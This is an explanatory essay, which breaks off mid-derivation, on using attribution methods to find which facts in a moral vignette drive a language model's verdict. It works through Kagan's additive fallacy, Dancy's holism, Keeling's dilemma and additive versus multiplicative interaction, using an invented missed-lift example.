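# Can attribution methods reveal which considerations a model treats as morally relevant?

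## The question and a worked case

Attribution methods divide a machine-learning model's output among the things that produced it. Several began in computer vision, where they showed which pixels an image classifier depended on. Researchers now apply them to language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. An attribution method for a language model gives each part of the prompt, or each internal part of the model, a number for its share in the answer.

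When a language model calls an act wrong, such numbers might show which facts about the act it treats as morally relevant. A *consideration* is a fact in the description of a case that might bear on the moral verdict, such as that someone made a promise or that someone got hurt. But considerations seldom affect the verdict independently. A broken promise may matter a great deal if somebody was relying on it and hardly at all if nobody was, which makes it unclear how much of the verdict to attribute to the promise alone.

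### Reading a verdict as a number

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities express a moral judgment if the prompt is written so that the next token has to give one. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives the example "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model may be more likely to continue with "justified" than with "wrong". In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) instead explicitly asked models to judge everyday situations. They offered the answers "It's good", "It's acceptable" and "It's wrong", each labelled with a letter, and recorded the probability of each letter. Here, a *verdict* is the probability p that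 the model answers "wrong".

It is often more convenient to express the same verdict as *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.90 has log-odds of about 2.20, and a probability of 0.10 has log-odds of about −2.20. The scale has no upper or lower limit, and it stretches the ends of the probability range, so going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70.

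Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, added up the probabilities of "acceptable", "yes" and their capitalised forms, did the same for "unacceptable" and "no", and took the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. If only these answers count, the result is the log-odds of "acceptable". Shi used this kind of scale because the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of the benchmark cases. When the probability is that low, an intervention on the model hardly shifts it, but can still shift its logarithm by a measurable amount.

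The number also depends on how the question is asked. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier work, that answer-token probabilities are sensitive to the labels and order of the options, and that the first token can point to a different answer from the one the model gives when it writes freely. The usual remedy for the order effect is to ask in both orders and average the results.

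Models that reason in writing before they answer present a harder problem. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, required written reasoning before the verdict. That reasoning had already settled the verdict, so the probability of the verdict word reflected an earlier choice. For such models it is better to run the same prompt many times and count how often the answer is "wrong". *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a tool for explaining language-model answers, does this with ten responses per prompt. Ten is few for estimating small probabilities, because if a model answers "wrong" one time in ten, about 35% of such batches will contain no "wrong" answers.

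### What receives a share

An *attribution* is a number given to each consideration or model component to represent its contribution to the verdict. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) use the word more broadly, to cover attribution to input features, to internal components such as single neurons, and to training examples. They argue that much the same techniques serve all three. Attribution to training examples explains where a disposition came from, but explaining what moves a verdict in a given case requires attribution to the input and the components.

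In tabular data, the features are the columns, but text has no columns, so someone has to choose the units. The smallest candidate is the token, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the question as how much the output would change if a given token were absent. But a single token rarely carries a moral consideration. Deleting "promised" from "he had promised to drive her" leaves "he had to drive her", which says he was required to drive her instead of describing the same case without a promise.

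Whole sentences are easier to interpret, and there are fewer of them. The method in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) works on prompts of roughly 15 to 24 sentences. Each sentence can be kept or left out, so the shortest of these prompts still has about 33,000 versions and the longest has nearly 17 million, and the method has to work from a sample of them.

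Sentences can also be too coarse. Boyle and colleagues describe a user who wanted to know why a model had advised a customer against a restaurant. The restaurant served only steak tartare, and the customer did not want raw meat. Attribution by sentence identified the two sentences with this information, but did not show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the *only* dish. The user then split the sentences into phrases such as "signature and only dish", which received high scores. A measure of how well the scores predicted the effect of deleting text rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

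For moral questions, the natural unit of attribution is a stated fact, because people cite facts as reasons. A fact may take up half a sentence or be spread over three, so removing it generally means rewriting the case. This takes more work than deleting words, but it assigns a number to something a person could argue about.

Most attribution scores come from three families of methods. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, score each feature by the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. Integrated gradients move the input in small steps from a chosen baseline to its actual value and add up the output's sensitivity to each feature along the way. Ablation removes or replaces part of the input or a component of the model and records how the verdict changes.

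### The missed lift

A driver does not turn up to give a passenger a lift. Two facts can vary: whether the driver had promised the lift (P) and whether the passenger is left stranded (S). That makes four versions of the story. Suppose a model answers "wrong" with the following invented probabilities.

| Version of the case | Probability of "wrong" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| No promise, not stranded | 0.02 | −3.89 |
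| Promise only (P) | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Stranded only (S) | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Promise and stranded (P and S) | 0.50 | 0.00 |

How much did each fact contribute to the 0.50? The model gives 0.02 to a bare no-show, so neither fact accounts for that part. That leaves a rise of 0.48 to divide between the promise and the stranding.

One way to divide the rise is to add each fact separately to the bare case. The promise alone raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.10, a gain of 0.08, and the stranding alone raises it to 0.20, a gain of 0.18. The two gains sum to 0.26, which leaves 0.22 of the rise unattributed.

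Starting from the full case and removing facts is just as reasonable. Removing only the promise lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.20, so the promise seems to be worth 0.30. Removing only the stranding lowers it from 0.50 to 0.10, so the stranding seems to be worth 0.40. These shares add up to 0.70, which is too high by 0.22, the same amount by which the earlier shares were too low. This 0.22 appears only when both facts are present, so adding the facts one at a time misses it and removing them one at a time counts it twice.

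If the last probability were 0.28 instead of 0.50, adding and removing would both give 0.08 to the promise and 0.18 to the stranding, which sum to the whole rise of 0.26. The actual probability is 0.22 higher, and somebody has to decide how to assign that difference. The four probabilities are compatible with splitting it equally between the two facts, splitting it in proportion to their separate effects, or listing it as a third entry for the pair.

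They are also compatible with more than one moral account of the case. On one account, the harm to the passenger is what counts, and the promise makes the driver answerable for it, while on another, the breach of the promise is what counts, and the harm makes it a serious breach. Someone with either view might well give verdicts in this pattern.

### Why people want the division

Much of the current interest comes from attempts to test whether language models are fit to give moral advice or to act on their own. Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, set out a programme for such tests in *Nature* in 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, summarises the programme's central distinction between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and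 moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model could perform well without being competent by imitating the surface of moral reasoning. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Haas and colleagues treat this as a standing weakness of tests that look only at whether the output is acceptable. They care about competence partly for practical reasons. If a model is to help decide who receives an organ transplant, they think evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that it will keep performing well across many cases.

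Haas and colleagues describe one obstacle as "moral multidimensionality". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains this to mean that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral and some of them irrelevant. In an example from UAB Reporter, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie is part of a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference to whether deceit is acceptable. Haas and colleagues therefore want test questions with a range of replaceable details, some relevant and some not. Adding the day of the week to the description of the missed lift would make it a small test of this kind, and a verdict that changed with the day would count against the model.

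Such details do sometimes change models' verdicts. Shaw and colleagues placed short, morally irrelevant passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before the cases that models had to judge. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, unpleasant passages raised the probability of "It's wrong" by an average of 48 percentage points. This result is extreme, and most of the models they tested were small. The effects were weaker in GPT-4.1, which was the largest model they tested and is now old.

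Ordinary moral benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting such failures because their cases usually leave out irrelevant details. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that almost all of them present cases with the relevant features already highlighted. It counted only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information from which to pick out what mattered.

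In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested what difference this makes. They gave six models from 2024 and early 2025 a set of 12 published vignettes and asked them to list the morally relevant features, weight them, attach reasons to them, reach a judgement and say what further information would help. Lay people answered the same questions, and 590 raters compared the answers in pairs without being asked for their own verdicts. The raters judged four of the six models better than the lay people at identifying the relevant features, and none worse. The second experiment used 12 new vignettes that avoided morally loaded language and included irrelevant details, such as the blue hair of a dying grandmother who asks for her life support to be switched off. On these vignettes, 586 raters judged three of the six models worse than the lay people at identifying the relevant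 features, and none better. The weakest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored −0.35 in log-odds, meaning that raters would prefer its answer to the lay answer about 41% of the time.

The reversal is suggestive, but its cause is unclear. The second set of vignettes was both new and cluttered, so the models may have done worse because they could no longer rely on having seen the cases in training, because the clutter distracted them, or both. The lay answers were also better than typical ones, because the researchers chose the best response to each vignette. But they did this in both experiments, so it cannot easily explain why the models led in one and trailed in the other. All six models are well behind current ones.

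The study by Kilov and colleagues also differs from attribution methods in what it measures. Its raters judged the features that a model *listed*. The models also had to give those features weights that added up to 100, and all of them did. These weights are a model's own account of its judgement, and Boyle and colleagues warn that such accounts often fail to match what actually drives the answer. An attribution method has the advantage of starting from changes in the verdict. In the missed-lift case, a model could report 40 for the promise and 60 for the stranding, but a reader couldn't tell from those weights that 0.22 of the 0.48 appears only when both facts hold.

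## What it means to treat a consideration as morally relevant

In the missed lift case, the model is more likely to answer "wrong" if the driver promised to come. Saying that the model *treats the promise as morally relevant* may mean only this. It may also mean that promises affect the model's verdicts generally, or that they affect them in the way reasons do. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

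### Four claims

The weakest claim is that a consideration changes the verdict in at least one case, and a single pair of cases can establish it. Showing that it changes the verdict in every case is much harder. The promise of a lift raises the probability of "wrong" by 0.08 if the passenger is not stranded and by 0.30 if the passenger is. But if the passenger had phoned that morning to cancel the lift, the promise might make no difference.

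The *average* effect of a consideration depends on which cases are averaged. For the same model, the promise adds 0.19 on average if half of the passengers in the test cases are stranded, about 0.10 if one in ten is, and about 0.28 if nine in ten are. The average can even be zero for a consideration that matters in every case. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) discusses a view of Kant's on which happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. If a model's verdicts followed this view, and a test contained equal numbers of virtuous and vicious people, the two effects could cancel and happiness would seem not to matter.

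The remaining claim is about the consideration's role. A reason counts for or against the act. A moral modifier switches a reason on or off, or makes it stronger or weaker, without being a reason itself. A cue changes the verdict without bearing on the case. The word "promised" would be a cue if the model had learned only that stories containing it tend to end with someone being blamed. Such a cue could change the verdict in every case, while a reason may not change it because another reason has already settled it.

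### Rachels's drowning cases and the additive fallacy

Moral philosophers were comparing cases that differ in a single fact long before anyone tested language models this way. In 1975 James Rachels used the technique to argue about euthanasia. Many people think it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient than to let the patient die, because they think killing is worse than letting die in general. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) describes two cases Rachels used to argue against this view. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and does not save him. Rachels expected readers to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. He concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that when an ordinary killing is worse, something else about it makes it worse.

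Shelly Kagan's reply has become the standard warning about such arguments. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, accused them of relying on a hidden assumption about how moral factors combine. Laid out in steps, Rachels's argument is this:

1. The two cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
3. If a factor is morally relevant, any two cases that differ only in that factor differ in moral status.
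4. So the difference between killing and letting die is not morally relevant in itself.

Kagan disputes step 3, which would be true if the moral status of an act were a sum, with each factor adding or subtracting its own fixed amount. He calls this the additive assumption. If killing always subtracted 10, every killing would be 10 worse than an otherwise identical letting die, so a single pair with no difference would prove that the amount was zero. Without the additive assumption, the drowning cases show only that killing is no worse than letting die in circumstances like those of Smith and Jones.

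Kagan questions the assumption that moral factors add, since they might multiply or combine in some other way. Suppose that blame is harm multiplied by responsibility. A sleepwalker has no responsibility, so he deserves no blame whether he breaks a vase or somebody's leg. Anyone who tested only sleepwalkers would miss that harm is relevant to blame, because it affects blame only when the person is responsible.

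Kagan also points out that one could describe an equally well-matched pair of cases in which the killing does seem worse. Hill gives one in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*. Jones stands to inherit if his six-year-old cousin dies, and he is about to release a painless, deadly gas when he notices that an accidental leak will kill the child anyway. In one version he does nothing. In the other he repairs the leak and then releases his own gas, which Hill judges to be at least slightly worse. One pair therefore can't settle the question, because the drownings would then prove that killing is no worse than letting die, while the gas cases would prove that it is.

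Hill thinks our judgments about the two pairs conflict, and he explains one of them away. He argues that our sense of a moral difference fades when a story draws attention to luck, as he thinks Rachels's story does. On Kagan's view, neither judgment needs explaining away, because the same factor can matter in one setting and not in another. The gas cases also show how hard it is to change only one thing. In the version where Jones repairs the leak, he evidently wants to do the killing himself, so the two versions differ in motive as well as in act. Hill replies that this motive is worse only because killing is worse. He may be right, but a reader who disagrees will not learn from the pair whether killing is worse.

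The same limits apply to any method that changes one fact in a prompt and checks whether the verdict changes. If it does, the fact, or something that changed along with it, matters in that setting. An unchanged verdict shows much less, because the fact could still matter in another setting. In a story with ten considerations, each present or absent, there are 512 possible combinations of the other nine for any one consideration. Deleting each fact once from the full story tests it against only one of those combinations.

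A verdict may also seem unchanged because it is measured as a probability. If a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.998 for Smith and 0.990 for Jones, the two verdicts look alike, although the odds of "wrong" are about five times as high for Smith.

*Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) reports that Kagan also thought it out of place to talk about the "contribution" of a single factor at all without the additive assumption. An attribution score is such a contribution. If Kagan is right, someone who divides the rise of 0.48 between the promise and the stranding needs a separate justification for the rule used to divide it.

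Brown defends addition, but in a way that gives little comfort to Rachels. Write v(X) for the value of X's being the case. On the simplest additive rule, the value of "X and Y" is v(X) + v(Y). Brown calls this rule naive and shows that it is absurd. "X and X" is the same state of affairs as X, so v(X) would have to equal 2v(X), and everything would have a value of zero. The rule goes wrong by counting overlaps twice. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" both include the weaker claim that she is virtuous or happy, so adding their values counts that claim two times. Brown's corrected rule adds to v(X) only what Y contributes beyond X:

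v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

This rule is compatible with Kant's view of happiness, because happiness no longer has to add the same amount to virtue as to vice. For the same reason, the rule does not support step 3 of Rachels's argument. Brown suggests renaming Kagan's fallacy the naive additive fallacy.

The correction keeps the total a sum by changing which items are added. "Either she is not virtuous or she is happy" has a value in Brown's sum, but hardly anyone would give it as a reason. Any table of verdicts can be made to fit a sum in a similar way. In the missed lift example, adding a separate term for the two facts together makes the sum correct but leaves open how much the promise contributed.

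### Reasons and the facts that modify them

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known critic of the idea that morality consists of principles, goes further than Kagan. He holds that a fact which is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason on the opposite side. He calls this view *holism* and the view he rejects *atomism*. Berker gives two of the usual examples. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it. If an act would give someone pleasure, that is normally a reason to do it, but when the act is torturing a cat, the pleasure arguably counts against it.

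Holists claim that a consideration could count differently in another case, so they can accept that it has counted the same way in every case so far. An irrelevant detail can likewise become relevant. Anyone who adds the day of the week to the missed lift example as an irrelevant detail has to check that the story doesn't also mention an exam on Tuesday, which could make the day relevant.

Philosophers have settled on four kinds of facts that make the difference in Dancy's account. The enabler, disabler and intensifier for the funny remark below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), which calls a disabler a defeater.

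| Modifier | Effect on the reason | Reason: the remark is funny | Reason: the driver promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabler | Switches it on | The audience will appreciate it | The driver made the promise freely |
| Disabler | Switches it off | The remark is also offensive | The passenger called off the lift |
| Intensifier | Strengthens it | The mood is too sombre | The passenger turned down another lift |
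| Attenuator | Weakens it | Most people have heard it before | The driver mentioned it only in passing |

A disabled reason differs from an outweighed one. If a remark's offensiveness merely outweighs its humour, the humour still counts for something and a funny enough remark might be worth making, whereas if the offensiveness disables the humour, making the remark funnier does not help. A researcher can test for this difference in a language model by making the joke progressively funnier while keeping the offence fixed, and checking whether the log-odds of approval change.

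Enablers are harder to identify. Suppose a model's probability of approving a remark is 0.70 if the remark is funny and the audience is receptive, and 0.10 in the other three cases. On Dancy's account, the humour is the reason to approve, and the audience's receptiveness only enables it to be one. But the two facts have the same pattern of effects, so a method that uses only these four probabilities and treats equal patterns equally must give them equal scores.

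A disabler seems easier to spot only because of which state of the fact we call its absence. Calling off the lift lowers the probability of "wrong" only when there was a promise, whereas the promise raises it without any help. If we instead describe the same fact as whether the passenger still wants the lift, it looks like an enabler, and the table is symmetrical again.

Several philosophers, including Brad Hooker, think we can do without these distinctions. They treat the modifiers as parts of one larger reason. The driver's reason to turn up is then "I freely promised a lift to someone who has not called it off and is relying on me", rather than just "I promised". This whole reason counts the same way wherever it occurs, so we don't need to say that a reason has been switched on or off. Dancy rejects the proposal. The encyclopedia's entry on particularism also describes the worry that if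 reasons are such large bundles of facts, the same reason will seldom occur twice, and it becomes doubtful whether people act for reasons at all.

The dispute affects which units an attribution should score. Hooker's side would give one score to the whole bundle, while Dancy's would score the promise and report separately what strengthened or disabled it. Both descriptions fit the same verdicts, so we cannot use a table of probabilities to decide between them. Bundles have a practical drawback, since ten facts that can each be present or absent yield 1,024 combinations.

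Holism is compatible with predictable verdicts. The encyclopedia's entry notes that Kant arguably treated happiness as a reason only when its pursuit was consistent with his supreme moral principle, so a rule can determine when happiness counts as a reason. Dancy's further claim, that no finite formula describes how reasons combine, cannot be true of a language model's verdicts. The model's weights are a finite list of numbers, and together with the prompt they fix the probability of every next token. That formula may be far too long for anyone to learn much from reading it.

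Berker uses this part of Dancy's view to ask what a holist can mean by a "reason". One possible answer is that a reason is a consideration that would settle the matter if no other reasons were present. Another is that a reason for an act is a consideration whose removal makes the act less right. In the missed lift example, the first corresponds closely to adding the promise to the bare case, and the second to removing it from the full case.

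Holists can accept neither the isolation test nor the removal test. By the isolation test, if lying counts against an act whenever it is the only relevant feature, then it is a reason against every act that involves it, which holism denies. The removal test fails because removing one fact may change what the others count for. In Dancy's example, I do something for a friend, and the friendship is part of what makes the act good. The act might still have been even better if the person had not been a friend, so removing a reason for an act can improve it. Berker's point is that holists must allow for cases with this structure, though many readers will doubt this description of the friendship case.

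Dancy could instead define a reason as whatever contributes to making an act right. Berker objects that this is clear only if reasons for an act always raise the total and reasons against it always lower it. If two reasons were multiplied together, a reason in favour would lower the total whenever the other reason counted against the act. Berker calls a rule for combining reasons *quasi-additive* if it avoids such reversals. Simple addition is one of many such rules.

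This middle position is useful for attribution. In the missed lift example, the promise raises the probability of "wrong" whether or not the passenger is stranded, so it makes sense to say that the promise counts towards "wrong" in these cases, even if no single number measures how much it counts. If a consideration raises the probability in some cases and lowers it in others, as happiness does on Kant's view, even the sign of its score depends on the mix of cases.

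### Cases that need both facts and cases that need either

Kagan asked why moral factors should add. In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling argues that they cannot, because an additive model cannot represent two ordinary kinds of case together.

In the model, each factor x has the value 1 if it is present and −1 if it is not, and a weight w that gives the direction and strength of the reason. For two factors, the total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. One ought to act if the total is greater than 0 on a *strict* threshold, or at least 0 on a *weak* threshold. "Ought" here means only that the act is permitted on balance.

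In some cases, one ought to act only if both factors are present. Keeling's moral example is a witness who has to say whether she saw the defendant plotting against the state. She ought to say yes only if doing so is both honest, because she saw it, and just, because the state is legitimate. In other cases, either factor is enough. For example, you promised your grandmother that you would give money to the homeless if you had plenty, and now you do and pass a homeless person who needs it. The promise and kindness are each a sufficient reason to give.

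With both weights set to 1, the totals are as follows.

| Factors that obtain | Total | Strict threshold | Weak threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | Ought | Ought |
| Only one | 0 | Ought not | Ought |
| Neither | −2 | Ought not | Ought not |

The strict threshold fits the witness case, and the weak threshold fits the gift case. No choice of weights lets an additive model with a single threshold fit both kinds of case. The total is w₁ − w₂ if only the first factor is present and w₂ − w₁ if only the second is. Because one total is the negative of the other, they cannot both be above zero, as the gift case requires on a strict threshold, or both below zero, as the witness case requires on a weak one.

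The threshold matters in the missed lift too. If "the model judges the act wrong" means that the probability of "wrong" is at least 0.50, the verdict requires both the promise and the stranding. If the threshold is 0.10, either fact is enough, even though the model and its four probabilities are the same. Recording only yes-or-no verdicts may therefore show more about the threshold than about how the model combines the two facts. Shapley values computed from these verdicts do not show whether both facts are required or either is enough, because the two facts get equal shares in both cases.

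Part of the dilemma comes from the coding. With −1 for a missing factor, the absence of a promise counts against giving as strongly as a promise counts in favour. It seems more natural for an absent factor to count for nothing, and Keeling considers coding it as 0. A strict threshold then handles the gift but not the witness, since neither weight could be positive, yet their sum would have to be. A weak threshold handles neither kind of case, because a total of 0 with no factors present would permit the act.

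Another remedy is to add a constant, or *bias*, to the total. With the original coding and weights of 1, a bias of −1 fits the witness case and a bias of 1 fits the gift case, but no single bias fits both. Combining the remedies works better, as Keeling concedes in a footnote. If absent factors are coded as 0 and the bias is −1, weights of 0.7 for each factor make both necessary, and weights of 2 make either sufficient. Keeling objects that nothing in our deliberation corresponds to the bias, which acts like an extra reason that nobody has. The objection is weaker against an additive description of a language model, because a model assigns some probability to "wrong" before any of the studied facts are present. In the missed-lift case, this constant is the bare case's log-odds of −3.89.

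Keeling's stronger evidence is that the same two factors can be jointly necessary in one case and separately sufficient in another. For example, a witness may have seen one, both or neither of two defendants enter a bank. She ought to say yes to "Did you see both?" only if she saw both, but to "Did you see at least one?" if she saw either. No fixed weights and bias for the two sightings can give both results.

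Defenders of addition answer that the basic reason is honesty, and that the sightings matter only because they determine which answer is honest. Roger Crisp and others hold that basic reasons add even if the reasons derived from them do not. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the related view that a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features. The argument assumes that some things have value that does not derive from anything else.

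The defence works well for some odd cases. Keeling describes a bomb that goes off only if exactly one of two switches is flipped. Two villains, unaware of each other, each try to reach one of the switches. We ought to panic if one villain gets through, but not if both do. No additive model can represent this pattern, with or without a bias term. But the villains' progress matters only because of the explosion, and if the explosion is the reason, there is only one reason, so there is nothing to combine.

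Keeling objects to the general defence on the grounds that there is no agreed list of basic reasons, so its supporters can always say that a troublesome reason is not basic. He therefore uses honesty and justice, which Crisp himself counts as basic. Honesty and justice are jointly necessary in the case of the witness to the plot. In another case, an examinations office has swapped your low mark with your friend's high one because you share a name. You find out, the examiner refuses to correct the mistake, and your friend is in tears. Telling your friend would be both honest and just, and Keeling thinks either honesty or justice alone would be reason enough to do it.

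He adds that denying the existence of either kind of case creates a problem. If no cases need both reasons, addition has little to explain, because a simpler theory would do, namely that you should act if you have one sufficient reason. Anyone who denies that there are cases in which either reason is enough has to explain why two sufficient reasons never occur together. The obvious explanation is that one disables the other, but then reasons lack the independent weights that addition requires.

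Keeling does not regard these arguments as decisive, and the exam story allows a reply. The friend's distress is a reason to speak whether or not speaking would also be honest or just. Keeling's proof covers stories with further reasons like this only if those reasons balance out. If they favour speaking in the exam story and silence in court, they act like a different bias in each story, and the proof does not rule out the additive model. This is hard to settle for human morality because nobody can list everything else that bears on the two stories. With a language model, one can at least rewrite the exam story so that the friend doesn't care about the mark, and check whether honesty or justice alone is still enough reason to speak.

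Even if the defence succeeded completely, it would help attribution only a little, because the facts in a prompt are mostly of the derived kind. Being stranded, for example, matters because it is cold, frightening or expensive, and if basic reasons do add, it is these reasons that add. A method that scores the stated facts would still have to account for any interactions in how those facts give rise to the basic reasons.

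### Telling relevance from influence

All of this assumes that the consideration affects the verdict because of what it means for the case. A superficial cue can have an equally large effect, so effect size alone can't distinguish the two. There is no agreed test, but three criteria seem reasonable. The effect should persist when the wording changes, depend on the content of the case rather than on a particular word, and be stronger in moral verdicts than in other judgments.

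Stability is the easiest criterion to check. If "he promised to drive her" raises the log-odds of "wrong" by 1.7, then "he gave her his word that he would drive her" should raise them by about as much. Checking is harder when a rewording slightly changes the commitment. "He swore on his mother's grave" expresses a stronger commitment than "he said he would be there", and a model should treat them differently, so the test needs paraphrases that people regard as equally binding. Stability also doesn't rule out every irrelevant cue. A model that judges more harshly after reading about a foul smell, as in the experiments by Shaw and colleagues, might do so however the passage described the smell.

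One can test whether a model responds to a promise or only to the word "promise" by varying the two separately. "He had promised himself a quiet evening" uses the word but makes no commitment to the passenger. "'I'll be outside at eight, count on me,' he told her" makes that commitment without the word. A model that treats promises as relevant should respond to the second sentence and not to the first. By the same standard, a model component that responds to the word "morally" wherever it occurs is not detecting a moral consideration, even if removing the component changes the model's verdict.

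Words that combine description with judgment are more difficult. Suppose the probability of "wrong" rises when the story's description of the driver changes from "did not come" to "let her down". The new phrase implies that she was relying on him, but it also conveys the narrator's disapproval, and the model may be responding only to that disapproval. One way to separate the two is to state the reliance in neutral words, such as "she had made no other arrangements", and see how much of the effect remains.

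The comparison with other judgments is meant to catch influences that are not specifically moral. If a detail makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, its effect on "Was this wrong?" is not evidence that the model treats the detail as morally relevant. But applied strictly, the criterion would exclude harm, one of the clearest moral considerations, because harm also affects non-moral judgments. The fact that someone was stranded should make the model more likely both to call the evening unfortunate and to call the driver's conduct wrong.

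A better comparison varies whether the driver is responsible. In one story the passenger is stranded because the driver stayed at home, and in another because a landslide blocked the road. If stranding raises the probability of "unfortunate" in both stories but of "wrong" only in the first, the effect on "wrong" is more than a general response to bad outcomes. If it raises "wrong" just as much in the landslide story, the model's judgment of the driver probably depends on the outcome alone.

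A consideration can meet all three criteria without being a reason. For example, a competent model should respond to the passenger's call to cancel the lift however the call is worded, and should ignore a call about something else. The call to cancel should also make the model less likely to say "wrong", but not less likely to say that the driver stayed at home. Yet on Dancy's account, this call removes the driver's reason to go and is not itself a reason to stay at home.

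## Additive and multiplicative interaction

Kagan's question of whether moral factors add, multiply or combine in some other way has a counterpart in epidemiology. Smoking and asbestos both cause lung cancer, and epidemiologists have long asked whether people exposed to both have a higher risk than the two separate risks would suggest. The answer depends on how the expected risk is calculated. Similarly, whether a promise and a stranding together affect a model's verdict more than expected depends on how their expected combined effect is calculated.

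### Smoking and asbestos

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses the following lung cancer risks, from a study published in 1986, to illustrate the problem.

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.0011 | 0.0067 |
| Smoker | 0.0095 | 0.0450 |

Write p11 for the risk with both factors, p10 for the risk with smoking only, p01 for the risk with asbestos only and p00 for the risk with neither. Smoking alone adds 0.0084 to the risk and asbestos alone adds 0.0056. If these effects simply added up, people with both exposures would have a risk of 0.0151. Their actual risk is 0.0450. The difference is the additive interaction, which Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, call the interaction contrast:

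p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 = 0.0450 − 0.0095 − 0.0067 + 0.0011 = 0.0299

Among 10,000 people with both exposures, that is 299 cases more than the separate effects predict.

The other common approach uses *risk ratios*, which divide each risk by p00. Smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.64 (RR10), asbestos alone by 6.09 (RR01), and both together by 40.91 (RR11). If the effects multiplied, the joint ratio would be 8.64 × 6.09, or about 52.6. The usual measure of multiplicative interaction divides the actual joint ratio by this product:

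RR11 / (RR10 × RR01) = 0.78

A value below 1 means the two exposures together multiply the risk by less than the product of their separate risk ratios. Using odds instead of risks gives a similar value, 0.80, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when an outcome is rare. So for the same four numbers, the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale.

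Some studies yield only ratios, because they start from a group of patients and a group of healthy people and so can't tell how common the disease is. Epidemiologists can still find the sign of the additive interaction with the *relative excess risk due to interaction*, or RERI, which is the interaction contrast divided by p00:

RERI = RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1 = 27.18

The size of RERI is harder to interpret than its sign. VanderWeele and Knol give an invented example in which the interaction contrast is 0.02 for both men and women, but RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women, only because the women's baseline risk is half the men's.

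### The missed lift on three scales

In the missed-lift example, the promise alone multiplies the probability of "wrong" by 5, the stranding alone by 10, and both together by 25. The table compares the actual probability with both present, 0.50, to the probability expected on each scale if they did not interact.

| Assumption | Expected probability with both facts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in probability add | 0.28 | 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.20 + 0.02 = +0.22 |
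| Ratios of probability multiply | 1.00 | 25 / (5 × 10) = 0.5 |
| Differences in log-odds add | 0.58 | −0.31 |

On the probability scale, the promise and the stranding together have a larger effect than expected from their separate effects, but on the other two scales they have a smaller one. All three calculations are correct for the same model.

RERI is 25 − 5 − 10 + 1 = 11, which looks large mainly because the baseline is only 0.02. It is also sensitive to small errors in the baseline. Suppose a researcher estimates the bare case's probability from 100 runs, and the model answers "wrong" once, twice or three times. With the other probabilities unchanged, RERI would be 21, 11 or 7.7, while the interaction contrast would be 0.21, 0.22 or 0.23. A researcher who has all four probabilities has little reason to measure the size of the interaction with RERI.

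Risk ratios also have problems when an outcome is common. In the missed lift, multiplying the baseline by both risk ratios gives an expected probability of 1.00 with both facts, so the model could not have shown a positive interaction on this scale. With a baseline of 0.03 and the same ratios, the expected probability would be 1.50, which is impossible.

The result also depends on whether one counts "wrong" or "not wrong" answers. The probability of "not wrong" is 0.98 for the bare case, 0.90 with the promise, 0.80 with the stranding and 0.50 with both. If the ratios multiplied, the last figure would be about 0.73, so the two facts together lower the probability of "not wrong" by more than their separate ratios predict. The facts therefore seem to reinforce each other if one counts "not wrong" answers and to dampen each other if one counts "wrong" answers. Log-odds avoid this problem because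 swapping the answers only reverses every sign. The serious choice for a model's verdicts is therefore between probability and log-odds.

### Why some interaction is unavoidable

Write a and b for the risk ratios of two factors on their own. If differences add, the joint ratio should be a + b − 1, and if ratios multiply, it should be ab. The gap between these expectations is

ab − (a + b − 1) = (a − 1)(b − 1)

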